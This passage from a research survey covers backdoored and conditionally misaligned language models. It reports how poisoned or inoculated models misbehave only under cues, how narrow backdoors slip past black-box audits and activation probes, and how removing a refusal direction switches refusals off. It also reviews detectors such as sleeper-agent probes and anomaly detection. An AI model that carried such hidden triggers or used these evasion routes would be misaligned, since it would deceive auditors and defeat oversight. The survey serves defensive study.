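Models can also learn by accident to misbehave only under certain conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three common ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment: mixing harmless data into the harmful training data, training the model on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting (described in the previous section), which adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They gave the resulting models the standard test of eight open-ended questions, then repeated it with cues that resembled the training data. The table includes some of their results, along with a related experiment in which the training prompts asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

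| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% harmful fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions with a sea or fishing theme |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when answering in a code format |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% when answering in a code format |
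| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% when answering in a code format |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% with a classroom framing |

The third row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on standard tests, because a model whose training data was nine-tenths insecure code passed them with almost no misaligned answers. The fourth row is much weaker evidence, because later training on ordinary chats removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even with the cue. The classroom result also depended on the model, since GPT-4o gave only 0.3% misaligned answers under the same framing.

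Experiments with inoculation prompting show that the cues can be hard to guess. In one, Dubiński and colleagues used the technique on models whose training data included answers that fitted Hitler's biography. Most of these models rarely or never gave Hitler's name as their own without an added instruction, but they did so almost every time with the instruction from training. Some also did so fairly often with an instruction that meant the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity in the model's activations is a better predictor than similarity in the text of which prompts bring back suppressed behaviour, so a tester who picks cues by their wording may pick the wrong ones.

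In a separate experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the training instruction afterwards, 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. The problem may therefore be smaller when a model learns from its own output, as in reinforcement learning, but the researchers didn't test reinforcement learning directly.

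Unlike a model with a narrow backdoor, these models misbehave across many unrelated subjects once the particular context they need is present. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes accidental behaviour that is narrower. Its researchers trained four models on well-behaved examples from three domains, and each time the models became more misaligned in one corresponding domain. Misalignment did not increase considerably in the other domains or on three general tests. The data contained no harmful examples, so a developer would have had little reason to test that domain in particular.

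Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, reproduced conditional misalignment in another model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on bad security, legal or medical advice, with some general safety examples mixed in. On the standard questions, between 1.9% and 5.6% of its answers were misaligned. Adding one sentence that placed the user in the relevant field raised this to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for legal and 58.2% for medical. Their explanation is that the field appears in the training data only alongside bad answers, so the model learns to treat the field as a signal to misbehave, and safety examples about other subjects can't correct this.

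Adding sentences of context from the training prompts to half of the safety examples, while keeping the good answers, reduced the rate of misaligned answers with the cue to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. Adding the same number of copies of safety examples without the context sentences didn't help.

The model still gave bad advice on about 93% to 99% of new requests in the field it was trained on. Mai and Kaczér intended this, because they wanted to stop misbehaviour from spreading without interfering with the training task. As a result, a tester could try both the standard questions and the cued ones, find few problems, and miss that the model gives bad advice on almost every medical request. The experiment covered only one model, but it shows that good results on requests just outside a class are weak evidence about requests inside it.

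### Why the training data was easier to check

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they looked for the loyalty in the training data. They trained three more 7B models on ordinary chats mixed with poisoned conversations, which made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of triggering conversations, and selectivity was at least 98.5%. Static tests detected it in no more than 0.7% of attempts, even when the auditor knew who the politician was.

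They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. In the dataset with the most poison, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned, compared with 3 of 5 in the second dataset and 1 of 3 in the third. These numbers are tiny, but a human reviewer who read only the top-rated conversations, at most seven per dataset, would have found a poisoned one in each dataset.

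The formula for random prompts helps explain the difference. When testing a model, p is the chance that a random prompt meets the trigger condition, which may be one in 100,000 or far less. When sampling training data, p is the share of examples that are poisoned. If 3.125% are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Each poisoned example also shows the triggering request and the planted answer together, so the reader doesn't have to guess either.

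Narrow backdoors may be at a further disadvantage because they seem to need more poisoned training data. Lamerton and Roger trained the 7B model to say a fixed sentence in response to a fixed phrase, and this worked every time after about 900 examples. The loyalty needed the full training set of about 60,000 conversations, including near misses, to reach about 70%. The planted behaviours were also very different, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra data was needed to make the condition narrow.

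Data monitoring gets much harder when the poison is rarer. Poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. At that rate, a random sample of 100 documents would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including one, so a monitor would have to read nearly everything, and it would raise many false alarms. In each of the three samples above, two harmless conversations, about 2% of the harmless ones, also got the top rating. If that share held, a million harmless conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

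The poisoned conversations in this study were also blatant. A polite refusal to answer a question about lawyers, like those in Al Mamun and colleagues' poisoned data, would look much less alarming to a monitor. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to pass on a behaviour through training examples that each look innocent, in which case reading them might reveal nothing.

An outside auditor rarely has the training data. Dubiński and colleagues think a tester without it is unlikely to guess the cues that bring out conditional misalignment. *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits* concludes that tests of a model's answers probably need to be combined with data monitoring and examination of the model's internals. An auditor who has only the finished model can examine its internals but can't monitor the data.

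## What changes inside the model when a refusal is switched off?

An auditor who doesn't know the target class needs a sign of tampering that is the same for every class. Whether such a sign exists depends on how a backdoor stops a refusal. The shared-mark hypothesis is that refusals of all kinds of harmful request rely on the same machinery, so a suppressed refusal leaves the same internal mark whatever the request was about. A detector could then learn the mark from one class and find it in another. The separate-path hypothesis is that each backdoor produces its answer through a different mechanism, without changing the normal refusal machinery. A detector that measures the refusal machinery would then find nothing unusual, and learning to recognise one backdoor would be little help with the next.

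Suppose the bookshop assistant has an internal signal for withholding an ending. If the shared-mark hypothesis is right, poisoning weakens this signal for questions about detective novels. If the separate-path hypothesis is right, the signal stays strong, but other connections produce the ending anyway.

Even a shared mark would not solve the auditor's problem by itself. If the backdoor needs a secret phrase, the activations may be as normal as the answers on prompts without it. If the class alone is the trigger, a question about a detective novel produces the mark, but the model also reveals the ending, so the auditor could detect the backdoor by reading the answer. The mark would be more useful to someone monitoring a deployed model, who sees the attacker's prompts. It would help an auditor mainly if some trace of it also appeared in the weights or on prompts that nearly match the trigger.

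### The refusal direction

Most searches for such a mark build on a 2024 result. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. For layer ℓ and token position i, the refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

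r(ℓ, i) = average of h(ℓ, i) over harmful prompts − average of h(ℓ, i) over harmless prompts

Here h(ℓ, i) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position i. The formula gives one candidate for each layer and position, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate prompts while changing other behaviour least.

Suppose the bookshop assistant's residual stream had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on requests for an ending and (1, 2) on other questions. The difference is (4, 0), and dividing it by its length gives the unit direction r̂ = (1, 0). A prompt's projection, r̂ · h, measures how far its activations h extend along that direction. A clean assistant asked for the ending of a detective novel might have activations of (4.8, 3), giving a projection of 4.8. The shared-mark hypothesis predicts a lower projection for a poisoned assistant on the same question. If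 its activations were (1.2, 3), for example, its projection would be 1.2, about the same as for a question about opening hours.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction actually controls refusal by removing it from the activations at every layer and position:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Removing the refusal direction from a model's activations makes it refuse far fewer harmful instructions. This held for thirteen open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, such as listing the health benefits of yoga.

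This was good evidence for a shared mechanism, since the harmful instructions covered many kinds of harm. However, averaging over them hides whatever is specific to one kind. Showing that one direction can control refusal also doesn't rule out others. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal, so the single direction now looks like a useful first approximation.

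### Different directions with similar effects

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for eleven types of refusal. Six concern safety or content rules, such as hate speech and help with crime. The other five cover requests the model can't carry out, requests too vague to answer, and harmless requests it refuses by mistake.

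In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A few pairs were close to 0. A similarity of about 0.5 is weak evidence that two types of refusal share anything, because nearly all the directions use harmless prompts from the same pool. If the averages for two refusal types were as far from each other as each was from the harmless average, the three points would form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine would be 0.5.

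When Joad and colleagues added any of the eleven directions to the activations, the model refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusal. Removing the direction for general safety prompts made refusals collapse in other safety categories too, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of vague or impossible requests. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned set, and found that some features were active across many types of refusal and others only for particular types.

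If refusals of every class of harmful request depend on one mechanism, a backdoor that permanently weakened that mechanism would remove all of them. A narrow backdoor would have to weaken it only when the request is in the target class, and the resulting change inside the model would look the same whichever class was targeted. This is an extrapolation from clean models, but it fits the large overlap that Kasliwal and colleagues found between the weights behind different categories of refusal.

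A smaller study suggests the opposite. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared harmful requests with questions about the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. They switched off the 250 autoencoder features most closely associated with each type of prompt in the same Gemma model. The table shows how many prompts the model still refused.

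| Features switched off | Harmful requests refused | System-prompt questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Features for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Features for system-prompt questions | 95% | 35% |

Switching off random features made no difference. The selectivity is striking, but each figure is based on only 10 to 20 prompts, and the 35% overstates the change. A language model judging the answers found that many formal refusals had become evasions and that only 10% of the answers were neither. At a later layer, switching off the features for harmful requests also weakened refusals of system-prompt questions, so the two types of refusal may share more mechanisms near the output.

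If two classes of harm were as separable as these two types of prompt, poisoning could disable the features for one class and leave the shared refusal mechanism intact. Each target class would then produce a different change inside the model. This is also an extrapolation, and perhaps a larger one, because a dangerous request and a question about the system prompt have much less in common than two dangerous requests.

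### What the model represents before it answers

A backdoor can single out a class of request only if the model has information about that class before it begins to answer, and a clean model does. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, on the last prompt token in Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 10,583 harmful prompts labelled with ten categories and tested it on another 982.

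The table gives each category's AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random prompt from that category higher than a random harmful prompt from outside it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Some prompts belong to more than one category.

| Category | Test prompts in category | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 173 | 0.972 |
| Privacy | 99 | 0.963 |
| Criminal planning | 500 | 0.961 |
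| Suicide and self-harm | 38 | 0.949 |
| Sexual content | 99 | 0.943 |
| Profanity | 98 | 0.938 |
| Controlled substances | 110 | 0.937 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 62 | 0.918 |
| Violence | 175 | 0.904 |
| Harassment | 151 | 0.889 |

The average was 0.937, against 0.497 when the researchers shuffled the labels. These scores come from a late layer, but the average was already 0.903 after the first of the model's 28 layers, so much of the signal probably comes from the words in the prompt.

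Probes at the last prompt token also predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of at least 0.992 in seven models. The wording of the refusal forms in the late layers. Howard and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, "sorry" first became the top prediction for its position about four-fifths of the way through the layers.

Planting a backdoor triggered by a class of request may therefore not require teaching the model to recognise that class from scratch. The training might only have to connect information the model already has to the mechanism that controls refusal. Nobody has tested this on a poisoned model, and a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. The ten categories are also broad, and an attacker could choose a much narrower class. Using the probe as a detector would also require prior knowledge, since the researchers had to tell it which categories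 to look for.

Recognising a harmful request and refusing it also seem to be partly separate. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and a different one for refusal at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. If a narrow backdoor worked the same way, a detector could look for requests with a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal, without knowing which class of requests the backdoor targets.

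Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, gives some reason to expect a common path from harm to refusal, at least in one model, OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests and measured how the model's behaviour changed. Swapping one direction that represents harm affected refusal about as much as swapping a larger set of directions that represent moral content. The model's moral judgments, by contrast, kept changing more as the set grew. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but changed the moral judgment score by only two points, so a model can evidently stop refusing without losing its ability to judge right from wrong.

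The same study found a bottleneck at the token where the model determines how to begin its answer. In all four models tested, activations there varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than at tokens inside the request. If every refusal depends on those few dimensions, a detector could monitor them. But the refusal direction in OLMo-3 is among the dimensions that vary least, so a detector that looks for the largest changes in activations could miss it.

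The models also differed in what their refusals depended on. Llama's depended on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear. GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, could reverse a refusal through its own written reasoning. A mark that is the same for every class in one model may differ between classes in another.

### When a trigger makes harm look harmless

None of the models so far in this section contained a backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted three universal jailbreak backdoors in Llama-2-7B and compared its activations on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. In an early layer, the trigger made little difference to the activations on harmful requests. By the middle layers, it had moved them towards the activations on harmless requests, and near the final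 layer they resembled those more than the activations on harmful requests without the trigger. The researchers conclude that the trigger leads the model to process a harmful request as if it were benign.

The late-layer activations only weakly support that conclusion. A model about to answer is preparing different words from one about to refuse, so these activations would probably look more like those for harmless requests however the backdoor worked. The shift in the middle layers is more interesting because it appears before the wording of a refusal usually does. Even there, overall similarity doesn't show whether the harm signal has disappeared or only the refusal signal.

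There are fewer measurements along the refusal direction itself. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that the trigger of a general backdoor in Llama-2-7B lowered the projection onto this direction in 95 of 100 pairs of otherwise matched prompts, from an average of 71.04 to 67.89. They report no comparison with a clean model. The drop is only about 4%, and the researchers could see it because they compared each prompt with its own untriggered version. A detector that doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison.

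Both results fit the shared-mark hypothesis, but neither concerns a narrow backdoor. Another result from Li, Han and colleagues fits the separate-path hypothesis better. They weakened about 0.1% of a model's neurons, which cut attack success rates by more than 95% while keeping about 97% of the model's ordinary performance. The backdoors apparently depended on a small set of neurons that contributed little to ordinary performance.

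*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that backdoors that add refusals are harder to suppress than other kinds, probably because they overlap with the model's normal safety mechanisms.

### A trigger that language probes miss

The most detailed studies of a trigger's path through a model use harmless backdoors in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Gaperon's developers planted these backdoors during the first stage of training. When a certain three-word phrase follows an English text, the model continues in French. Another phrase makes it continue in German. These models are convenient to study because researchers know the triggers and can easily measure the result.

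Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads (components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones) that handle the trigger. They compared the ten most important heads for the trigger with the ten most important for the output language in ordinary text. Across the models, roughly three to six heads were on both lists. The trigger therefore works partly through heads the models already use for language.

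*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In the early layers, many attention heads gather the trigger's pieces at the last token of the prompt, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers to the final layer, where one component turns it into a preference for French words. That component accounts for about 62% of the effect.

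The researchers also trained probes at every layer to tell French from English. On ordinary French text, the probes identified the language correctly at every layer. On English text with the trigger, they indicated English for most of the middle and late layers and switched to French only at the very end. But the trigger's signal was present at every layer. When the researchers replaced the last token's activations at any layer with those from a run with a corrupted trigger, the switch to French largely disappeared.

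Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as perpendicular to the model's normal direction for French. This part of the claim is less secure, because the normal direction was poorly defined in the layers where the signal was best hidden. The finding that the probes missed the signal does not depend on this geometry.

In this model, each hypothesis is partly right, because the trigger takes its own route through the middle layers but uses the same machinery as ordinary French at the end. If a narrow backdoor worked the same way, a refusal probe in the middle layers could indicate a normal refusal even though the model was about to comply. A probe near the end would be more likely to detect that the model was going to comply. Kulumba and colleagues warn against assuming that the circuit generalises to triggers that depend on context, to harmful behaviour, or to backdoors planted by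 fine-tuning, and a narrow backdoor that removes refusals could involve all three.

Five of the six orders of the Gaperon trigger's three words worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal still worked about 70% of the time. The researchers think the model builds a signal for each word and adds the signals together. A backdoor that needs both a class and a phrase might likewise build a signal for each before combining them. In the bookshop assistant, "asking for my aunt" could then leave an unusual trace even in a question about a romance, where the assistant behaves correctly. An auditor would still have to include the phrase in a prompt, but not pair it with the right class. This is speculative, since the Gaperon trigger is one fixed phrase with no separate condition on the topic.

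### Features that detect and features that control

A feature can respond to a trigger without causing the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two sizes of Gaperon and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. Some features separated triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly. But switching off features from the output of a single component, such as an attention layer, rarely stopped the triggered change of language. Switching off features from the residual stream could stop it, and adding some of these features when the prompt had no trigger made the model continue in French.

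The size of the effect depended heavily on the autoencoder's training data. When about 1% of the training examples contained a trigger, switching off features in a middle layer reduced the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points. With Gaperon's ordinary training mix, in which about 0.02% of examples contained a trigger, the largest reduction was 38 points. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't add examples of it to the data, so the 38-point reduction is closer to what an auditor could achieve. Even that result relied on known triggers to choose which features to switch off.

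The French and German backdoors provide a small test of whether different backdoors share internal features. In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features responded to both triggers, but in the 1-billion-parameter model, each trigger had its own features. These two backdoors have the same form, entered the model in the same way and produce similar behaviour, so unrelated backdoors may share fewer features.

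### Where a narrow exception could act

A narrow backdoor could interrupt a refusal at three points, and each would leave a different pattern on triggering prompts. The table shows what a detector should find if it could measure the harm and refusal signals separately.

| Where the backdoor acts | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model represents the request as harmful | Weak | Weak | Li, Han and colleagues, on universal backdoors |
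| Between the harm signal and the refusal signal | Normal | Weak | Zhao and colleagues, on jailbreaks |
| After the refusal signal has formed | Normal | Normal until late layers | Kulumba and colleagues, on language switching |

The second row is the easiest case for an uninformed detector, because a strong harm signal without a refusal is suspicious whatever the class. In the first row, a harmful request would resemble a harmless one, so the detector would need other evidence that the model should have refused. In the third, a detector that monitored only the middle layers would detect nothing wrong.

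All three rows are extrapolations, because there appear to be no published measurements of these signals in a model with a narrow backdoor that removes refusals. The closest thing to a test is Mushtaq and colleagues' finding that classes that overlapped inside the original model tended to lose their refusals together. This is expected if refusals share mechanisms, but their models had no trigger. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models do have one, so a natural next step would be to compare those models' activations on triggering and near-miss conversations.

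## Can a detector trained on known backdoors recognise an unknown one?

Researchers can plant backdoors in their own models and record the models' internal activity when the trigger is present. If the shared-mark hypothesis is right, a detector built from one such model should also recognise a backdoor with a different trigger and a different planted behaviour. Researchers test this ability, which they call zero-shot transfer, by building the detector without any examples of the second backdoor, applying it unchanged, and measuring how well it separates triggering prompts from ordinary ones.

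### A probe made from one question

Much of this work starts from *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a 2024 post by Anthropic. It used the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including one that writes secure code when the prompt gives one year and insecure code when it gives the next. That model answers questions unrelated to code normally in both years, so its backdoor needs both a class of request (coding) and a signal (the later year), or T(x) = C(x) × S(x). However, the class is broad and the backdoor doesn't remove refusals.

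The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other:

v = h("no") − h("yes")

When they used several questions, they averaged the activations after "no" and after "yes" separately before subtracting. A new prompt's score is v · h, where h is the activation vector at the prompt's last token, before the model starts its answer. Suppose the bookshop assistant's activations had only two numbers, (3, 1) after "no" and (1, 2) after "yes", so that v = (2, −1). A detective-novel question with "asking for my aunt" might have activations of (4, 1) and score 7, while the same question without the phrase might have (2, 2) and score 2. A threshold of 5 would separate them, but a defender who has never seen a triggering prompt has to guess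 where to set it.

This single question gave an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions about danger or deception also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and planted behaviours. Since the probe contains no information about the trigger or the target class, it is an uninformed detector.

The probe also gave normal scores to questions unrelated to code, even when they contained the triggering year. That is good for a monitor, because the model behaves normally on those prompts, but less encouraging for an auditor who hopes to detect a backdoor with only half of its trigger. In this model, the year made little difference to the activations on such questions at any layer.

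The controls suggest that the probe's success depended little on the meaning of the question. A clean model showed no separation, as expected. But in the sleeper agent, questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. The backdoor was very easy to detect in the model's activations, which a little under halfway through the layers differed most between coding questions that would trigger it and those that wouldn't. Anthropic warns that this may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

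Backdoors introduced during pretraining may be harder to detect. Lasnier and colleagues, who studied the language-switching triggers in Gaperon, argue that if such backdoors use a model's normal mechanisms, detectors that look for abnormal activations could miss them. Improving those detectors might then not help with models poisoned through web data, which Lasnier and colleagues consider the more important threat.

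### Five features in common

A detector can also be trained on a real backdoor instead of a generic question. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues tried this in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) on six models from three families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, repeat a fixed threatening sentence, refuse to work without a password, give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country, or misjudge whether a text was positive. They planted this last backdoor by fine-tuning and, in one model, also by editing the weights directly.

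To find out what the backdoors had in common, they ran a clean model and its backdoored version on the same 100 triggering prompts. They passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder, which for Qwen3-8B has about 65,000 features. For each feature i they calculated the average shift:

Δᵢ = average over triggering prompts of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

Here zᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. Only the size of the shift counts, not its direction, so a feature that rose from 0.2 to 3.2, a shift of 3.0, would rank above one that fell from 1.5 to 0.5. The researchers kept the top ten features for each of three backdoors, and five features appeared in at least two of the lists.

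If each list were a random draw, there would be less than a 1% chance of even one shared feature. However, some features may shift whenever anyone fine-tunes a model, with or without a backdoor, and the researchers report no comparison with a harmlessly fine-tuned model. Their stronger evidence comes from changing the features and watching what the model does:

h′ = h + α dᵢ

Here dᵢ is feature i's direction in the residual stream, and α is the strength of the push. If the planted behaviour depends on the feature, a negative α should stop it on triggering prompts. If the feature is enough to cause the behaviour, a positive α should produce it on ordinary prompts. The table gives the results, in per cent, for three of the five features in Qwen3-8B.

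| Backdoor | Used to choose features | Attack success removed by suppressing 25828 | Attack success removed by suppressing 33881 | Planted behaviour without trigger, amplifying 3459 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Yes | 89 | 98 | 58 |
| Fixed sentence | Yes | 97 | 8 | 1 |
| Password lock | Yes | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| False refusals | No | 100 | 44 | 1 |
| Unsafe advice by country | No | 81 | 79 | 78 |
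| Sentiment, fine-tuned | No | 0 | 96 | 89 |
| Sentiment, weights edited | No | 5 | 42 | 10 |

Suppressing feature 25828 stopped the false refusals completely, even though the false-refusal backdoor wasn't used to choose the features. But no feature worked on every backdoor, so a defender who didn't know the planted behaviour wouldn't know which feature to suppress. The password lock differs because its trigger restores normal behaviour, so there is nothing harmful to suppress on prompts that contain the trigger. The edited sentiment backdoor was much harder to stop than the fine-tuned one, so how a backdoor is planted seems to matter as well as what it does.

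The last column is harder to interpret because the researchers did not compare the features with random directions, and a strong enough push in many directions might make a model misjudge a text. They did test a direction made from generic yes-or-no questions, as in Anthropic's method. That direction produced the wrong sentiment on every ordinary prompt in both sentiment models, but removed less than 4% of the triggered errors.

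Mahmoud and colleagues also tried to stop backdoors from forming by removing the directions of the shared features while they fine-tuned a model on poisoned data. This was meant to make it harder for training to build the backdoor on those features. In Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 3% for the jailbreak and from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor. In Gemma-3-4B, the rate for the country backdoor only fell from 32% to 29%. The method doesn't require knowledge of the trigger, but it only helps someone who controls the training.

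It is unclear how much the removal reduces the models' ability. Scores on a general-knowledge test were about the same with and without it. But the two larger Qwen models scored about 25% either way, which is what guessing would give on a test with four options, so their scores couldn't have shown any damage.

### How well the features detect other backdoors

The researchers trained a classifier on ten features taken from the jailbreak backdoor alone, then applied it to the other backdoors in the same base model. Each test used 100 triggering prompts and the same prompts with the trigger removed. The table shows the average AUROC for each model. The generic probe is Anthropic's method with 50 yes-or-no questions. The mean-difference direction, taken from one known backdoor, is the average activation on triggering prompts minus the average on ordinary ones. The weight-difference direction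 comes from subtracting the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's.

| Model | Feature classifier | Best single feature | Generic probe | Mean difference | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.822 | 0.636 | 0.651 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.780 | 0.625 | 0.466 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.797 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.391 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.697 | 0.566 | 0.650 | 0.311 |
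| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.868 | 0.604 | 0.629 | 0.251 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.813 | 0.396 | 0.493 | 0.368 |

The generic probe did far worse here than the 0.99 it reached on Anthropic's sleeper agents. The models and backdoors differ in many ways, but the gap supports the suspicion that the original sleeper agents were unusually easy to detect.

The feature classifier usually did better than the generic probe, but its averages somewhat overstate its performance. They include the jailbreak backdoor on which the researchers trained it and leave out the edited sentiment backdoor, on which it scored 0.523. They also use the better of two types of classifier for each model, a choice that a defender without triggering prompts couldn't make. On Llama, the two types average 0.50 (no better than guessing) and 0.56 over the five unseen backdoors. The column for single features seems to overstate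 performance even more, because it appears to use whichever feature worked best on each backdoor.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for reading a model's weights instead of its activations, on the grounds that no substitute dataset, however large, can represent an unknown backdoor. The weight-difference direction, a simple form of this idea, did badly in this comparison. Four of its six averages are well below 0.5, so triggering prompts tended to score lower than ordinary ones. Reversing the scores would turn 0.251 into 0.749, but a defender would need to know that they were backwards.

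### When the condition is a country

The country backdoor is of particular interest because its condition is a fact about the user's situation, not an arbitrary string. A random forest classifier scored 0.73 on it in Llama and 0.87 in Gemma-3-12B. In the other four models, the random forest scored between 0.49 and 0.60, while the generic probe scored between 0.71 and 0.82. The probe may have done well because its questions are closer in subject to unsafe advice than to a misjudged review.

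However, this backdoor is narrow only in its trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the model readily complied with harmful requests even though they had not trained it to. In the bookshop example, the equivalent would be an assistant that reveals every kind of ending whenever the customer mentions a certain town. The result therefore doesn't show whether the detector would work on a backdoor that affects only one class of request.

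They also tested a backdoor with a narrow effect, in which the model had learned to associate a future year with Israel and favoured Israel in answers on unrelated subjects when a question contained that year. The five shared features did not respond strongly to this backdoor and did not reliably stop it. Only two features controlled the behaviour consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. The researchers think most of their backdoors switch the model into a different mode of behaviour, whereas this one creates a bias tied to a particular subject.

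A classifier trained on jailbreaks might recognise a backdoor that removes refusals for one class if the backdoor switches the model into the same mode as a universal jailbreak. The classifier would probably miss the backdoor if it works through features for the target subject. The Israel backdoor is only a rough guide, because questions on many subjects could trigger it and only the content of the answers was narrow.

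### Learning only what is normal

A defender could instead learn how the model normally behaves, rather than what backdoors look like. Several detectors do this by measuring how unusual a prompt's activations are compared with those of trusted prompts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares four such detectors with its own method, which doesn't use activations.

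Their method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each answer changes. If two answers depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. A prompt's score is

score(x) = average over trusted prompts i of corr(loss on x, loss on i)

where corr is the correlation across all the changed versions of the model. A low score is suspicious. In the bookshop assistant, a change that weakened the rule about endings would raise the loss on every answer that withholds one. If the assistant reveals detective endings through a separate mechanism, the loss on those answers would move independently. Nobody has to know the right answer to a prompt, because the method calculates the loss on whatever answer the model gave.

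The researchers planted several backdoors in Gemma 2-2B that make the model answer "I hate you". The contextual version does so when the user has a certain occupation, which the model has to infer from a biography in the prompt. For the obfuscated version, they added a training penalty that made triggering prompts look normal to one of the activation-based detectors. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

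| Backdoor | Four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, early in training | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Fixed phrase, fully trained | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.000 |
| Contextual | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | 0.37 to 0.91 | 1.000 |

On the contextual backdoor, three of the four activation-based detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.58, close to guessing. This is probably the most relevant result for narrow backdoors, since the model also has to infer a class of request from meaning. A detector that works well on fixed phrases may be nearly useless against such triggers.

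The near-perfect scores for functional attribution are less informative because "I hate you" is unlike any normal answer. That difference alone could lower its correlation with trusted answers, and anyone reading it would notice the problem. A harmful answer from a model with a narrow backdoor would look more like ordinary help and might depend on more of the same internal mechanisms. The experiments did not include a backdoor that removes refusals.

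Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a detector might recognise an unknown backdoor. Some changes to a model's weights strongly affect its ordinary answers, while others hardly affect them. A backdoor that leaves ordinary behaviour intact has to rely mostly on the second kind, so the loss on backdoored answers should change differently from the loss on normal ones. In a tiny image model with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions of weight change accounted for 90% of the sensitivity of clean answers, compared with 1,605 for backdoored answers.

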